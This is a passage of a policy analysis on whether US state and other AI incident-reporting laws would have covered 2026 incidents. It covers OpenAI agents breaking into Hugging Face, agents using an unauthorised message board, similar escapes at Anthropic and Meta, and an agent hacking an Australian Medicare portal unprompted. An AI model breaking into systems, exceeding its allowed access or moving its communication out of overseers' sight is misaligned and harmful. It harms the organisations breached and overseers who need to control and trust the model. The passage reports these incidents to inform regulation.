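Congress could still override the state rules with a federal law. Days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state regulation of AI, according to National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass something similar, the Daily Herald reported.

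Each of these states can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own reporting rules. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

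The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. Nothing suggests that the breach met the law's thresholds for injuries or damage, so it would have to qualify under the deception category. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but they did so in tests of their hacking ability, and it is debatable whether using an unauthorised message board counts as deceiving the developer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, which did not trigger the law either.

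OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August the company asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

The word "could" would require developers to report danger before any harm occurred, as in the older industries, but only danger to another organisation. When OpenAI's staff found the message board on 27 June, the agents were using one of the company's own systems, so OpenAI might not have had to report anything until the agents threatened another organisation.

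Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's 2025 text had a similar trigger, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that text. This kind of trigger fits the Hugging Face breach much better, though OpenAI could still have argued that a message board did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm.

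A broader trigger would also have needed a short deadline. OpenAI told the public within a day of connecting its agents to the breach, so a 72-hour rule would not have sped up that disclosure. The better opportunity was on 27 June. If the message board had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eight days before the agents set up their second board, whereas the nuclear industry's 60-day evaluation would have lasted until 26 August.

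State officials would probably not have stopped the tests that week, and SB 53 does not give them that power. The report could still have helped inside OpenAI. To write it, someone would have had to find out what the message board was for and explain it to a person senior enough to approve the report. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents still lacked that information a week later.

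### Three months to learn of the Medicare breach

On 18 June US time (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. The agent did not have the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs.

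| Australian date, 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
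| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator had learned of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI said it found the incident while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend". The size of the review could explain why OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the break-in, but not why it then took another four weeks to tell Australia.

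The email's destination and wording made the government's delay more likely. OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public, where no one saw it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and wrote that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. It did disclose that the model had read internal files, and it offered a briefing. But a busy analyst could easily have mistaken this report of a break-in by OpenAI's own agent for a helpful tip about a flaw. Services Australia spent the next few days checking whether the flaw was real.

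Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Two days later, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke to Sam Altman and made the breach public. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was also unacceptable. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

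The harm seems to have been small. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". He described the protection around it as a fairly low fence, but he was concerned that the agent had got past it without being asked to.

It took 92 days for the prime minister's office to find out, and 83 of them passed before OpenAI sent the email. The American laws would not have shortened that wait, because nobody was hurt. If SB 53 had covered the break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August. Under a 72-hour rule, the deadline would have been 15 August, almost four weeks before the email.

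But that report would have gone to California. SB 53 allows officials to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. A company could comply fully without anyone telling the victim of the break-in. Australia plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Would regulators receive too many reports?

A rule triggered by danger is harder to apply than one triggered by a death, and companies afraid of a fine may report everything. EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8e Reporting* (2015) describes how misunderstandings of "substantial risk" led chemical companies to file needless reports and fail to file required ones.

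Even so, the number of reports has been manageable. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* counts 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, or about 515 a year. The agency now expects 552 a year from 35 companies. It estimates that its staff spend 3,963 hours a year on the notices, or about seven hours per notice. The companies spend about 50 hours on each.

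There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies. If ten developers each filed 16 reports a year, as the chemical companies do on average, and each report took seven hours to screen, one official could screen them all. AI reports would probably take longer, because someone might have to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done. If they took ten times as long, the state would need about six officials.

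The chemical industry's experience suggests that missing reports deserve at least as much attention. In 1991 the EPA started a voluntary programme to get companies to comply with a reporting duty that was already 14 years old, and by 1996 it had reached settlements with 123 companies. The agency's guidance on what to report is more than 20 years old, and the manufacturer 3M recently pointed out parts that were confusing or out of date. The EPA acknowledges that the guidance is not binding, so a company that follows the law still has to judge for itself what counts as a substantial risk.

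The EPA also accepts reports marked "For Your Information" from companies that are unsure whether a danger qualifies. It expects only about five a year. A similar category could let AI developers report near misses, but judging by the EPA's estimate, few would probably use it unless they had to.

### Could secrets leak?

An AI developer has good reason to worry about what happens to its reports. A detailed report of how an agent escaped could help someone make another agent escape, and a government office that stored many such reports would be an attractive target for hackers.

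SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records law. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. When officials pass on an incident report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The state will publish only anonymised totals and general information, once a year.

These protections also limit what everyone else can learn. Critics of SB 53 complain that its transparency measures don't give the public full visibility, according to CalMatters (2025). The EPA is more open and publishes chemical notices after removing confidential business information, so other manufacturers and trade unions can see them. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had given an early warning about its own models' break-ins, without the technical details, the other two might have checked their tests sooner.

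### Does a duty to report make people less candid?

Lawyers may advise staff not to write down their suspicions if a regulator could later use the record against the company. The Medicare breach shows that this concern is realistic. Australian security agencies had not detected the break-in before OpenAI revealed it, and Albanese then said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. Another developer in the same position might conclude that staying quiet is safer.

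The drug rules offer a partial solution. A company can report a suspected reaction without admitting that its drug caused it, and may later deny that it did, though the report can still lead to questions or a lawsuit. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. It protects good-faith statements about catastrophic risk that are reasonable in the circumstances, but only from the law's own ban on false or misleading statements.

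A legal duty to report should encourage companies to disclose incidents if it makes hiding them cost more than reporting them. California's maximum fine is probably too small for that. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that a hidden incident has a 50 percent chance of coming out anyway. With a $1 million fine, hiding it would cost an average of $25.5 million, about half as much as reporting it. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for reporting to be cheaper.

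The European fine could be large enough. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, 3 percent is $300 million. Hiding the same incident would cost an average of $175 million if the regulator imposed the maximum. This calculation leaves out the reputational damage of being caught, which might matter more than the fines. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although an individual executive might care more about a personal penalty, such as the one in the nuclear rule.

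A large fine also gives a company more reason to avoid finding incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it chose to search old records. The American deadlines start when a developer discovers or identifies an incident, or has reason to believe that one occurred, so a company that never looks may never have to report. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training and testing would help close that gap.

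### Can the authorities use what they receive?

Regulators have failed to act on reports before. GM's reports to the US government showed deaths and injuries from the Cobalt's ignition switch years before the recall, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed with its supervisors' warnings still unresolved. Services Australia's handling of the OpenAI email shows that even getting a message to the right person can take days.

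The EPA's record is more encouraging but hard to measure. Staff screen every chemical notice soon after it arrives, though this review is not a full risk assessment and often leads to no immediate action. The EPA has used the notices to develop testing requirements and advise people about health risks. Many companies have also told the agency that they changed labels, warned workers or stopped production in direct response to the data they submitted. These are the companies' own accounts, and the EPA does not say how many would have done the same without a duty to report.

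An official reading an AI incident report would have to decide quickly whether a short description concealed a serious danger, and California's form might not contain enough information to tell. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the urgent ones from the rest. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one person who has studied the problem.

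Ziosi and colleagues see California's SB 53 partly as a way to collect evidence for future laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of a law that leads to few immediate interventions, but it depends on whether the reports cover the incidents that matter. So far, SB 53 has missed the Hugging Face breach and similar escapes at two other companies.

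The authorities also differ in what they can do about an urgent report. The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, whereas SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking the law but not stop a dangerous test. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of incidents by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.
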